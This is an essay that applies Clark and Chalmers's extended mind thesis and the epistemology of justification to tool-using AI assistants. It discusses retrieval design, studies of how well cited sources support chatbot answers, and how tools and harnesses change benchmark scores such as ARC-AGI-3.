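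They argue that a process's own nature determines whether it is cognitive and, in particular, that a cognitive process must involve content that isn't derived from convention. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from how English speakers use them, whereas his brain states, in their view, get their meaning naturally. They also argue that, on the evidence so far, brains process information by different principles from tools such as phones and DVD players.

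Clark replies that the notebook has a cognitive role within the larger system that includes Otto. He says nobody thinks the notebook could remember anything by itself, but neither could a single neuron. To show that conventional symbols can be part of a memory, he imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words and read them later. We would surely count those images as part of the Martians' memory, even though the words get their meaning from convention.

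Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. They propose a different requirement, that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means. An assistant that retrieves a wrong closing time, repeats it and can't correct itself when someone points out the error would have a weak claim to meeting it.

The accusation of fallacy is fair against anyone who argues from connection alone. But Clark and Chalmers argue from what the notebook does, so a critic has to show that this differs from what memory does in some way that matters. The demand for non-derived content raises a more basic problem for AI. A language model learns from text whose meaning depends on human conventions. If nothing in the network has meaning of its own, the model has no mind, by this standard, for a database to extend.

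### Tools that support a mind

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends a more cautious view called embedded cognition. On this view, people depend heavily on tools and surroundings when they think, but the thinking happens inside them. We may need to know about something to understand a process even if it isn't part of that process. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, a historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion. Rupert argues that if both views explain the facts equally well, we should prefer the one that changes less of what we already believe.

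He also argues that notebooks and human memory behave too differently to belong to one scientific kind. In one type of experiment, people learn a list of married couples and then hear that everyone has divorced and remarried. They learn the new couples more slowly than they would learn a list of new names, because the old pairs interfere. Someone who wrote both lists in a notebook would not have this problem. People also remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence to connect them. It would make no difference who wrote the sentence if they could look up the pair in an open notebook.

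Clark accepts these differences but denies that they matter, because he never claimed that the two kinds of storage work alike. He says that something is a stored belief because of how it guides reasoning and action once someone retrieves it. He also suspects that the processes inside the head differ from one another as much as they differ from the notebook.

Each side has a good point, but about a different question. Rupert's evidence is a strong reason for psychologists not to expect one theory of memory to cover both brains and notebooks, but a weaker reason to deny that Otto believes the address, because we don't ordinarily judge what people believe by how fast they learn lists.

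Calderon and colleagues found that models have trouble recalling facts when a question is reversed. A search engine has no obvious reason to share this weakness, since the same passage answers the question in either direction. Weights and databases can both contribute to what a system knows, but a tester who wants to predict errors should therefore treat them as different kinds of storage.

### How far would the mind spread?

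Another objection is that the thesis counts far too much as part of the mind, which philosophers call cognitive bloat. Rupert's example is directory assistance, the telephone service that gives out people's numbers. Otto can always call the operator, can do so easily, and trusts the answer. If the first three conditions were enough, he would already believe the correct number of everyone in the directory, including people he has never heard of.

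The fourth condition would solve this problem, because Otto never consciously accepted all those numbers. But Rupert objects that it would also give the head back the special status that the thesis was supposed to deny it, because conscious acceptance happens inside the head. Supporters can accept this, since they only claim that some parts of the mind are outside the head. Rupert replies that it would then be more natural to call the notebook a tool that Otto uses.

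Clark relies more on automatic trust, which excludes most of the internet as long as people check what they find there. Strangely, this implies that someone who believes every search result would have a larger mind than someone who compares sources, because the more gullible person comes closer to meeting the conditions.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose criticism Clark discusses, points out that other people can sabotage notebooks and other external records or use them to deceive, so users have a reason to check them. Clark answers that people often don't check what they perceive, which is why magic tricks work. That may be true of people, but it is a poor model for an AI system that reads pages anyone can edit. Designing the system to trust every page would help it meet Clark's condition but make it easier to deceive.

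### Digital Andy

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) tested these ideas on a real system. They built Digital Andy, which answers questions in Clark's style using his published work. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, so the developers didn't have to train the model on that work.

They started with 58 publications (7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited volumes). They extracted the text with software and removed notes, figures and reference lists, which left about 980,000 words. They divided this text once into 7,931 paragraphs, averaging about 124 words, and again into 1,086 longer sections.

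Another OpenAI model turned each piece of text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The embeddings and the text went into an online database. When someone asks a question, an app obtains an embedding of the question and compares it with the stored ones. If $q$ is the question and $c$ is a stored piece of text, the squared distance between them is

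$$d(q,c) = \sum_{i=1}^{1536}(q_i - c_i)^2,$$

where $q_i$ and $c_i$ are the $i$th numbers in the two embeddings. The app selects the 20 nearest paragraphs, or the 5 nearest sections, depending on a setting. It puts them in a prompt with the user's question and an instruction to use the retrieved information. It then sends the prompt to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with a further instruction to answer as Andy Clark.

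Smart and colleagues asked the model 20 questions in four conditions: retrieving paragraphs, retrieving sections, without retrieval, and without retrieval but with an instruction to impersonate Clark. Without retrieval or the instruction, the model didn't recognise Clark's term "wideware" and took a question about Otto to be about the German name. It answered both questions correctly with retrieval, but also with the instruction alone, so it had apparently learned something about Clark's work in training. The researchers judged the answers informally and used only the first reply to each question, so their comparison illustrates the differences between conditions more than it measures them.

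Another question, about Clark's cat, Lolo, depended much more clearly on the database. The model answered correctly only when the app retrieved paragraphs rather than longer sections. The search found the paragraph that mentioned Lolo by name, but it missed the same detail in the longer sections because they also covered other topics.

### Why its makers say it isn't extended

Smart and colleagues considered two reasons to deny that Digital Andy is an extended AI system. The first is that the database may be redundant, since the model already has some of the information in its weights. Otto, by contrast, needs his notebook because he can't remember the address.

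They concluded that redundancy doesn't matter as long as the system uses what it retrieves. Suppose Inga knows the address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. She would then be relying on her notebook just as Otto relies on his, and her ability to remember the address would make no difference. Similarly, someone who works out 777 × 999 on paper is using the paper even if she could have done it in her head. Digital Andy's answers differed from those of the model without retrieval, which suggests that it used the passages it retrieved.

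The second reason, which they call the agency problem, was decisive. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the model in Digital Andy never starts a search. The app receives the question, searches the database, writes the prompt, sends it to the model and displays the answer. Smart and colleagues observe that it would make at least as much sense to say that the model is part of the app's extended processing.

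Their verdict therefore depends on choosing the model as the thing to be extended. Early in the article, "Digital Andy" means the model together with the information it receives, but in the argument about agency it means the model alone. If we started instead with the whole system, including the app, it would begin its own searches and the agency problem would disappear. But we could hardly call the database an extension of a system that included it from the start. According to a footnote, the authors don't all agree about the importance of the agency problem, and the views expressed are those of the lead author, Smart.

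### Agents that choose when to search

Many newer systems avoid both problems. In active retrieval, which Smart and colleagues discuss, the model searches only when it is likely to answer badly from its weights, as when it assigns a low probability to the words in its first attempt. The model's own output triggers the search, which supplies information the model probably couldn't have produced otherwise. Some assistants also choose when to search the web, without an explicit instruction.

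An agent that starts its own searches meets the standard that Digital Andy failed, even though software around the model has to run the search and insert the results. Otto also needs his hands to turn the pages of his notebook, but he is still the one who looks up the address.

That doesn't mean the agent also meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Whether it does depends partly on whether it searches the web or its own notes. A web page it retrieves for the first time resembles the guidebook that Otto consulted once. The agent hasn't accepted the page's contents before, and a well-designed agent won't trust them automatically.

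Notes that the agent writes itself are much better candidates for being part of the system that knows. Suppose the museum assistant reads on a page that the museum opens at ten on Mondays and saves this in a file. If it always checks the file before answering, finds the note easily and relies on it, the note meets the first three conditions. The assistant also wrote the note because it had accepted what the page said, at least in the sense of using it in an answer. A strict reading of the fourth condition would require this acceptance to have been conscious, and whether it was is a separate question.

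These notes may do even more for a language model than the notebook does for Otto, because without them or some other record, the model would keep nothing from the earlier conversation. But a company can replace the model and keep the file. Unlike Otto's brain, the new model would then rely on notes it never wrote or accepted, although the system as a whole accepted them in the past.

Careful design also makes the conditions harder to meet. Opening hours change, so a good assistant should check an old note against the museum's website instead of trusting it automatically. The conditions fit notes about stable facts better, such as the user's name or the year the museum opened.

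Even an agent that met every condition might not know anything. Otto plainly has beliefs apart from those in the notebook, and the argument shows how he might have a few more. Smart and colleagues doubt whether we can credit Digital Andy with any beliefs, and suggest that readers who share this doubt call the retrieval "extended computation" instead. An agent could be an extended computing system without believing, and therefore without knowing, that the museum is open. Checking its notes against the museum's website might bring an agent closer to meeting Shanahan's requirement for beliefs, but the same checking makes it fail Clark's test of trust.

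### Drawing the boundary by task

Another approach stops looking for one permanent boundary. Edwin Hutchins, whose work on distributed cognition Rupert discusses, studied how a team navigates a large ship. He treated the team as a cognitive system that could remember or perceive things no single member did. He placed the boundaries of such a system where interaction among its people and instruments drops sharply, which need not be at the edge of anyone's body.

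Trott applies this idea to language models. To explain how a system produced an answer, we should include the parts that were relevant to producing it. For a model with a search engine, these are the model, its calls to the engine and, at a minimum, the web pages it accessed for that operation. The system therefore doesn't include the billions of other pages in the index.

The words "at a minimum" leave some room for argument. A search engine ranks the museum's official page first partly by comparing it with other pages, so pages the assistant never opened can also affect the answer. How much of the index to include depends on what the tester wants to explain. A tester investigating why the assistant misread a page can ignore the rest of the index, but would need to consider it to explain why the assistant chose an unofficial page.

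Rupert warns that if we count a new system whenever two things interact in some relevant way, we may end up with a huge number of systems, many of them very short-lived. This matters little to a tester, who may only need to explain one answer, but it matters more to anyone who wants to say what the system knows, because we normally expect knowledge to last. A system that begins to exist when the search starts can't have known yesterday that the museum would be open.

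Trott also describes *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, a 2024 framework that distinguishes actions on the outside world, such as visiting a website, from actions on the agent's own memory, such as searching its stored records. Under this distinction, the assistant's notes are always internal and the museum's website is always external, whichever supplied the answer.

### The museum's opening hours

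Suppose three AI assistants correctly say that a museum opens at ten on Monday. In the first, the model calls a search engine and finds the museum's website. The second is the museum's own chatbot, whose software searches a store of notices for every question. The third looks up a note it saved after an earlier conversation. The table shows whether, on each view, the source of the hours is part of the system that gives the answer.

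| Criterion | Web page | Store of notices | Saved note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity principle: the source does a job that we would call cognitive inside a head | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Constant use, easy access and automatic trust | No | Probably | Yes, if the assistant always checks and trusts its notes |
| The same conditions plus past acceptance | No | No | Yes, if it also accepted the hours when it wrote the note |
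| The model starts the retrieval | Yes | No | Yes |
| The source has non-derived content | No | No | No |
| Embedded cognition | No, it is a tool | No, it is a tool | No, it is a tool |
| Boundary drawn by task | Yes, for this answer | The notices it used, for this answer | Yes, for this answer |

The web page and the store of notices get opposite results on two of these criteria. The chatbot consults its store for every question and has instructions to rely on it, so the store does well on constant use and trust, but the chatbot's model never starts a search. The first assistant's model does start a search, but it finds a page that it may never use again and perhaps ought to check. The saved note has the best overall claim to be part of the system, though Rupert would still exclude it, as would Adams and Aizawa.

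Much of this disagreement is about what the assistant knows before it looks anything up. Once the software has put the hours in the prompt, the network processes them, and where they came from matters mainly for whether they justify the answer. Until then, the third assistant resembles Otto before he looks up an address, and on Clark and Chalmers's view it may already believe that the museum opens at ten. The first assistant is more like a visitor who knows only that the museum has a website.

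Where we draw the system's boundary also changes how we describe a test. If the first assistant gets the hours wrong after a tester turns off its search engine, Rupert would say the tester has tested the same assistant without one of its tools, while on Trott's approach she has tested a different system.

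## Whether an answer obtained through a tool is justified

Wherever we draw the boundary around an AI system, we can ask whether its tools give it good grounds for its answers. A museum's web page may justify the claim that the museum opens at ten, but only if the page is right, the search finds it and the model reports it correctly. If any of these conditions fails, the answer can lack support even if it is true.

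### From query to answer

When a visitor asks about Monday's hours, the model first has to decide whether to search. If it doesn't, only its training can support the answer. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3 searched the web on 140 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

If the model does search, a poor query can bring back the hours of a different museum, even though the query itself isn't evidence. The search engine then selects which pages the model receives. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's, so two assistants can answer the same question from quite different evidence. A page supports the claim about Monday if it gives Monday's hours and its author was in a position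 to know them. The model must then read the page correctly and claim no more than the page supports.

Some systems repeat this last step many times. In a deep research system, several models search and take notes, and another model turns the notes into a long report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. To find where support was lost, they used an AI judge to check sentences from each component against the material that component had received. In TrajectoryKit, one of the three systems they tested, which uses the same model throughout, 14.9% of the sampled sentences in summaries of single documents contained mistakes, compared with 50% in the notes that drew on those summaries. These percentages are rough, since the judge agreed with people on only 76% of a small sample from another system, but the gap between them is large.

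### Three kinds of tool

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) divides tools into observers, computations, and generators. Observers, such as sensors, report on the state of the world. Computations, such as a program that sorts a list, transform existing observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims.

A calculator performs a computation by methods that people have proved correct, so its result is as good as the numbers the model enters. The model can still enter the wrong numbers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. One question was how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. Gemini took the total up to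 1 August, 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals and answered 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the total included the arrivals on 1 August, so a calculator would have given the same wrong answer from those numbers.

A search engine is harder to classify. Romanchuk and Bondar count a database query as an observation of the world, but a museum's database contains whatever its staff typed in. Strictly, the assistant observes only that a page gives ten o'clock as the opening time. To conclude that the museum opens at ten, it has to rely on the page's author, much as a person relies on someone else's word. That author may be a language model. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of US news articles, so a search that is counted as an observation may return claims that a model generated.

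A second language model is the clearest case of a generator, even when the software presents it as an expert tool. Without a search engine, it can answer a question about the museum only from its training. Its answer might be correct, or even better than the first model's, but nobody has checked the museum's hours.

### Semantic laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar object to software that treats all these results alike. They define the warrant of a claim $P$, meaning the support that makes it acceptable, as

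$$\text{warrant}(P) = \langle O, I \rangle,$$

where $O$ is the set of observations behind $P$ and $I$ is the set of rules that lead from those observations to $P$. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds an observation or an independently validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly supported claim passes through a tool or another trusted interface and the system then treats it as strongly supported, although no such step has taken place.

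In one example, an agent that runs on GPT-5 mini can call a tool named "risk_expert", which sends the task to GPT-5.2 and returns that model's opinion. The software records the opinion as a tool result, as it would a sensor reading, and the agent bases its recommendation on it, even though no one has measured the risk.

Romanchuk and Bondar also present a theorem that such circular support is inevitable under three assumptions. These are that the software treats claims from agents and tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets generated claims affect how firmly the system asserts things. One model's claim can then raise the status of another's even when no observation supports either, and using a better model doesn't change this. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the theorem matters only if real systems meet them. They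 say that most agent frameworks do, but they support this with short code sketches rather than a survey of systems in use. They propose labeling each tool by its kind and never counting a generator's output as an observation.

Romanchuk and Bondar describe semantic laundering as an architectural form of the Gettier problem, because a claim acquires the status of knowledge even though its justification is unconnected to what makes it true. The software makes by design the error that Smith made by accident in his belief about the coins. But the comparison is loose, because a laundered claim is closer to an unjustified claim that looks justified. Unlike Smith's belief, it may be false, and by Romanchuk and Bondar's own standard it was never justified, since they accept only observations and admissible rules as justification.

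### Is a reliable pipeline enough?

A reliabilist would ask how often the whole pipeline is right, whatever its parts are called. If recommendations made with the risk tool are correct 95% of the time, they may be justified even though a language model produced them. Romanchuk and Bondar agree with reliabilists that confidence and fluent argument don't justify a claim, but the two sides disagree about whether a good record is enough when the system has made no new observation.

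A second model can improve that record. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{(0.8 \times 0.8) + (0.2 \times 0.2)} \approx 0.94.$$

If the second model always repeats the first one's errors, agreement leaves the probability at 80%. The theorem treats these two situations alike because a generator produced the second opinion in both. But someone deciding whether to rely on the answer needs to know which situation they are in. Models that learned from similar text may well share many errors, so a tester would have to measure how often they fail together.

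This reply does not refute the whole argument. The tool boundary adds no justification, since the second model's opinion would be worth just as much if the software labelled it an opinion. Someone also has to establish the 95% by comparing the recommendations with actual outcomes, using observations from outside the pipeline. Even a good record doesn't show which evidence led to a particular decision, which an auditor of a medical system might need to know. A pipeline can therefore be reliable enough to justify its answers and still be unsuitable for some uses.

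*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a proposal from Google researchers, takes an openly reliabilist view, on which a system's outputs can be justified if it reliably tracks the truth, whether or not it understands what truth is. But the proposal bases trust on more than reliability. It also asks developers to demonstrate an agent's competence, make its claims open to refutation, give it epistemic virtues, and provide technical records of where its information came from. Such records would help with the auditor's problem. The proposal also warns that human review of AI agents' work could become obsolete, which would remove one way to check whether the agents are still reliable.

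### Sensitivity and safety

Philosophers have proposed two conditions that are more specific than a general record of success. Robert Nozick defended sensitivity in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not have held it had it been false. Because it is unclear whether an AI system has beliefs, we can apply the condition to what it asserts. If $A(p)$ means that the system asserts $p$, sensitivity requires

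$$\neg p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg A(p),$$

where the arrow with a box means "if the first were the case, the second would be". The system must use the same method in the imagined situation, which for an assistant means the same model, instructions and tools.

Safety requires that the belief could not easily have been false. In Ernest Sosa's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares with others, the formula for an assertion would be

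$$A(p) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; p.$$

The two formulas aren't equivalent. Suppose the assistant says that nobody has forged the museum's website. A perfect forgery would have fooled it, so the claim isn't sensitive. If forging the site would be very difficult, the claim may still be safe, because the assistant could not easily have been wrong.

Philosophers also disagree about how much error safety allows. Sosa and Timothy Williamson allow none in any situation close to the actual one. Duncan Pritchard allows a few errors in situations that are somewhat less close. Williamson adds that we can't decide which situations are close enough without relying on our judgements about who knows what. So a tester who rewords a question a hundred times gets an error rate for those wordings, but still has to argue that they were the right ones to test.

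Arithmetic needs a different test. 777 × 999 could not have been anything but 776,223, so a tester can't ask what the assistant would say if the product were different. Pritchard instead asks whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief about something else. For an assistant with a calculator, this means trying other calculations and checking whether the model enters them correctly.

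Full Fact's daily questions test both conditions, though Full Fact didn't present them that way. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister in July, but DeepSeek still named Starmer on 15 September. Its answer didn't change when the facts did, so the earlier, correct answer was probably not sensitive. Full Fact also asked the chatbots when England last won a major football trophy. According to TRT Haber, several gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others, so even their correct answers could easily have been wrong.

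### An outdated page that happens to be right

Suppose the outdated page from the earlier example was on the museum's own website. The page was right only because the museum opened on Monday for a public holiday, but the assistant reported it accurately, so the visitor had good reasons for her true belief.

Bertrand Russell described a similar case in 1948. Someone looks at a clock that reads noon and correctly believes that it is noon, but the clock stopped twelve hours earlier. If she had looked a few minutes later, she would have been wrong. The visitor would have been wrong on almost any other Monday, so her belief isn't safe. It isn't sensitive either, because the old page would have read the same if the museum had been shut.

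This is a better example of a Gettier case than the risk tool, and labelling tools would not prevent it. Romanchuk and Bondar say that distinguishing observation, computation and generation systematically excludes the conditions for Gettier cases. But if we count the website as an observer, as they count a database, the assistant has done everything their remedy requires. The fault is in the connection between the museum and its page.

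Chatbots give outdated information often enough to matter. In Full Fact's test, Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the current weekly allowance for asylum seekers, although £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots used the same confident tone whether or not an answer was up to date. A publication date beside each answer would help only if it showed when someone last checked the information.

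### Swapping the source

A tester can check directly whether the model's answer depends on the page. She changes "ten" to "eleven" in a saved copy of the museum's page and gives the model that copy, keeping everything else the same. Because models can answer the same question differently each time, she repeats this many times with both versions. If the answer usually changes to eleven, it depends on the page. If it stays at ten, the model is probably relying on its weights, and citing the page would misrepresent where the answer came from.

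The technology journalist Thomas Germain in effect tried this on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* recounts that he published a blog post ranking himself first in a made-up hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google's summary listed him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs. Google's answer can also be wrong when its source is right. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's site, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

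The hot-dog case shows why following the source can't be the only aim. A good assistant should follow the museum's own page about its hours but be wary of an anonymous blog that contradicts it. A tester should therefore alter reliable and unreliable sources separately and check whether the answer changes more often when the reliable ones are altered.

A successful swap also doesn't show that the answer is sensitive to the truth. For that, the page must change when the museum's hours change, and the answer must change with the page. The table compares four assistants that all give the correct answer that the museum is open. One of them is in a position like Henry's. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Henry sees the only real barn in a county full of convincing barn façades.

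| How the assistant got its answer | Would follow an altered page? | Sensitive? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a page that the museum always keeps up to date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From an outdated page that is right because of the holiday | Yes | No | No |
| From the one genuine page among many convincing fakes | Yes | Probably | No |
| From its weights, when the hours have not changed for decades | No | No | Probably |

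The swapping test gives the same result for the first three assistants, although only the first assistant's answer is clearly both sensitive and safe. To tell them apart, the tester has to look beyond the model, for example at how promptly the museum updates its website or which other pages the search might have returned.

### How often cited sources support the answer

Outsiders usually can't alter what a commercial assistant reads, so most studies compare its answers with the pages it cites. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used an AI judge to compare each one with the text of the cited pages.

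The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. They supported every claim in 41.9% of the overviews. The judge matched human verdicts on 98 of 100 sampled claims. According to the researchers' university (WashU, 2026), the 11% of claims without support is an upper limit, partly because the researchers couldn't read most social media posts and some pages, such as weather forecasts, had changed by the time they saved them. If the missing posts supported every doubtful claim in overviews that cited such posts, the figure would fall to about 5.3%.

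Webb (2026) reports a much lower rate of support in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, including ones that check claims, examined 1,609 overviews that answered questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. About 91% of the overviews were correct, but only 39% were correct and fully supported. Across all the overviews, the sources supported 67% of claims. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, whereas Xu and colleagues used the whole page, which may explain part of the difference. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for.

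Oumi also compared overviews from two versions of Google's model on the same 158 questions. With the newer version, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of overviews that were correct and contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. A reliabilist could regard the newer version as an improvement, but it is worse for a reader who wants to check the answer.

Cited sources often provide weaker support for the claims in longer reports. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions with cited reports. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. The share of supported claims fell with more searching. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79%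 to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures may understate the support, because the method applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the AI judge counted uncertain cases as failures. But other studies also found low rates. *DeepTRACE* (2025) put the citation accuracy of three AI search engines at 40–68%. In the three deep research systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, cited sources supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the sentences that needed a citation. Instructing the best of these systems not to use information without a citation raised its score by about five percentage points. So did giving its report-writing model extracts from the original pages instead of another model's notes.

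A system may have evidence for a claim even when the citation is missing or mistaken. Amani and colleagues also studied conversations donated by 613 people, along with records of the pages each assistant retrieved. Across these conversations and their own experiments, 30–46% of claims were supported by the citation right after them. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% were supported only by pages that the assistant had retrieved but never cited. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in anything retrieved, and these were less accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.33 for claims supported only by an uncited page and 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation. Claims that relied on uncited pages were nearly as accurate as the cited ones, but readers had no easy way to find the evidence for them.

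## How test scores change when tools and software are attached

A cited page may support an assistant's answer even if the model could have given the same answer from its weights. To find out how much the tools help, a tester can ask the same questions with the tools on and again with them off. The tool gain is the difference in accuracy:

$$G = A_{\text{with tools}} - A_{\text{without tools}}.$$

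Suppose a museum assistant answers 120 of 200 questions correctly without its search engine and 170 with it. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, so the tool gain is 25 percentage points.

This gain is a net figure. The search engine might have corrected 58 answers and made 8 right answers wrong, perhaps by finding outdated pages, or it might have corrected 50 and made none wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the results question by question.

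The gain also depends on how much the model can do unaided. Suppose a search engine raises a weak model's score from 40% to 80% and a strong model's from 85% to 95%. The gain is 40 points for the first and only 10 for the second, although the search engine removes two-thirds of the errors in both cases. So even if the gain shrinks from one generation of models to the next, the tool may be just as useful on the questions the model can't answer alone.

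### Where a gain comes from

Most obviously, a tool can raise a model's test score through retrieval, by supplying a fact that the model couldn't recall. A gain can also come from extra computation, better software or leaked answers.

A calculator adds computation by doing arithmetic for the model, and a search engine can add it indirectly, because the model writes more text when it plans a query and comments on the results. Reasoning alone can help a model recall facts, so some of the gain from searching might have appeared without reading any pages. A tester can check this by having the model write the same amount of text before it answers without search.

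Software is harder to hold constant, since developers who add a tool often also rewrite the instructions and change how the system checks its work. Its effect can be large even when the model stays the same. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment in which Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra model control physical robot arms and try to stand three bottles upright. The model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with new controls that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, with the same limit on calls to the model. Ten attempts per set of controls is a small sample, but if the controls made no difference, all five failures would occur with the original controls less than 2% of the time.

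If the assistant finds the test's answer key online, its score goes up without any improvement in its ability, so it will do no better on questions that have no key.

AI companies often publish two scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, one with tools and one without. The tools commonly include both a search engine and a way to run code, so the gap between the scores doesn't show which of them helped. To separate their effects, evaluators need to run the test with neither tool, with each one alone, and with both. The gains from each tool alone may not add up to the gain from using both. For example, to work out how many visitors a museum receives per square metre, a model may have to find two figures and divide them, and either tool alone might not be enough.

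Google's FACTS suite scores memory and search separately, which can show whether a model is weak at recalling facts or at looking them up. But subtracting the memory score from the search score measures the gain from the search tool only if both parts use the same questions. Otherwise, the difference may only mean that one set of questions was easier.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

Changing the software around a model, called a harness, can change its score even when no search engine is involved. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system in simple games it has never seen, without explaining the rules or the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one harness and 70.3% in another, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The perfect score cost about $4,100,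 compared with $24,200 for the lower one.

These percentages aren't accuracies. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. The score for each level is

$$s = \min\left\{1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right\},$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the model takes. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 70.3% could come from finishing every level with about 19% more actions than the baseline, or from finishing some levels efficiently and others not at all. Because of the squaring, a harness that saves the model a few wasted moves can raise its score a lot. A model that cuts its actions from 20 to 10 on a level with a baseline of 10 goes from 25% to 100%.

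ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports on an earlier version of the model, explains how the two harnesses differ. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes from one move to the next, but has to decide what to put in them. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense a conversation when it grows too long, which is called compaction.

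OpenAI had drawn attention to the same features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see a list of recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gave only a combined figure for the two changes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

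With the Standard harness, the model is rather like Otto. It can rely on its notes, but it no longer has the thinking that led to them. The Provider Adapter gives it something closer to Inga's memory.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
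|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness adds 36 points at the highest reasoning setting and more than 80 at the low one, so no single figure describes its effect. The amount of reasoning makes a large difference when the model keeps only its notes and almost none when the software preserves its earlier work. The last row is odd, partly because the model did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Also, with reasoning set to none, the adapter should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points, so retained reasoning may not fully explain the gain.

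ARC Prize's testing policy says that it doesn't give models web search and that it discloses any other tools it turns on, such as code execution, so outside retrieval is an unlikely cause of the gain. Extra computation is also unlikely, because the model used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved in both harnesses. Both harnesses used the same games, so an earlier leak would probably have helped the model in both. The most likely explanation is the software, mainly how it handles the model's own past work.

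### How the harness changes the ranking

The adapter raises some models' scores more than others, so it can change how they rank. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on that harness and 97.5% with an adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which gives one score per model without naming the harness, lists GPT-6.2 first with 100%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 97.7% and Gemini 4 Argon with 97.5%. The three models look nearly equal on that page, although Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are more than 30 points apart on the Standard harness.

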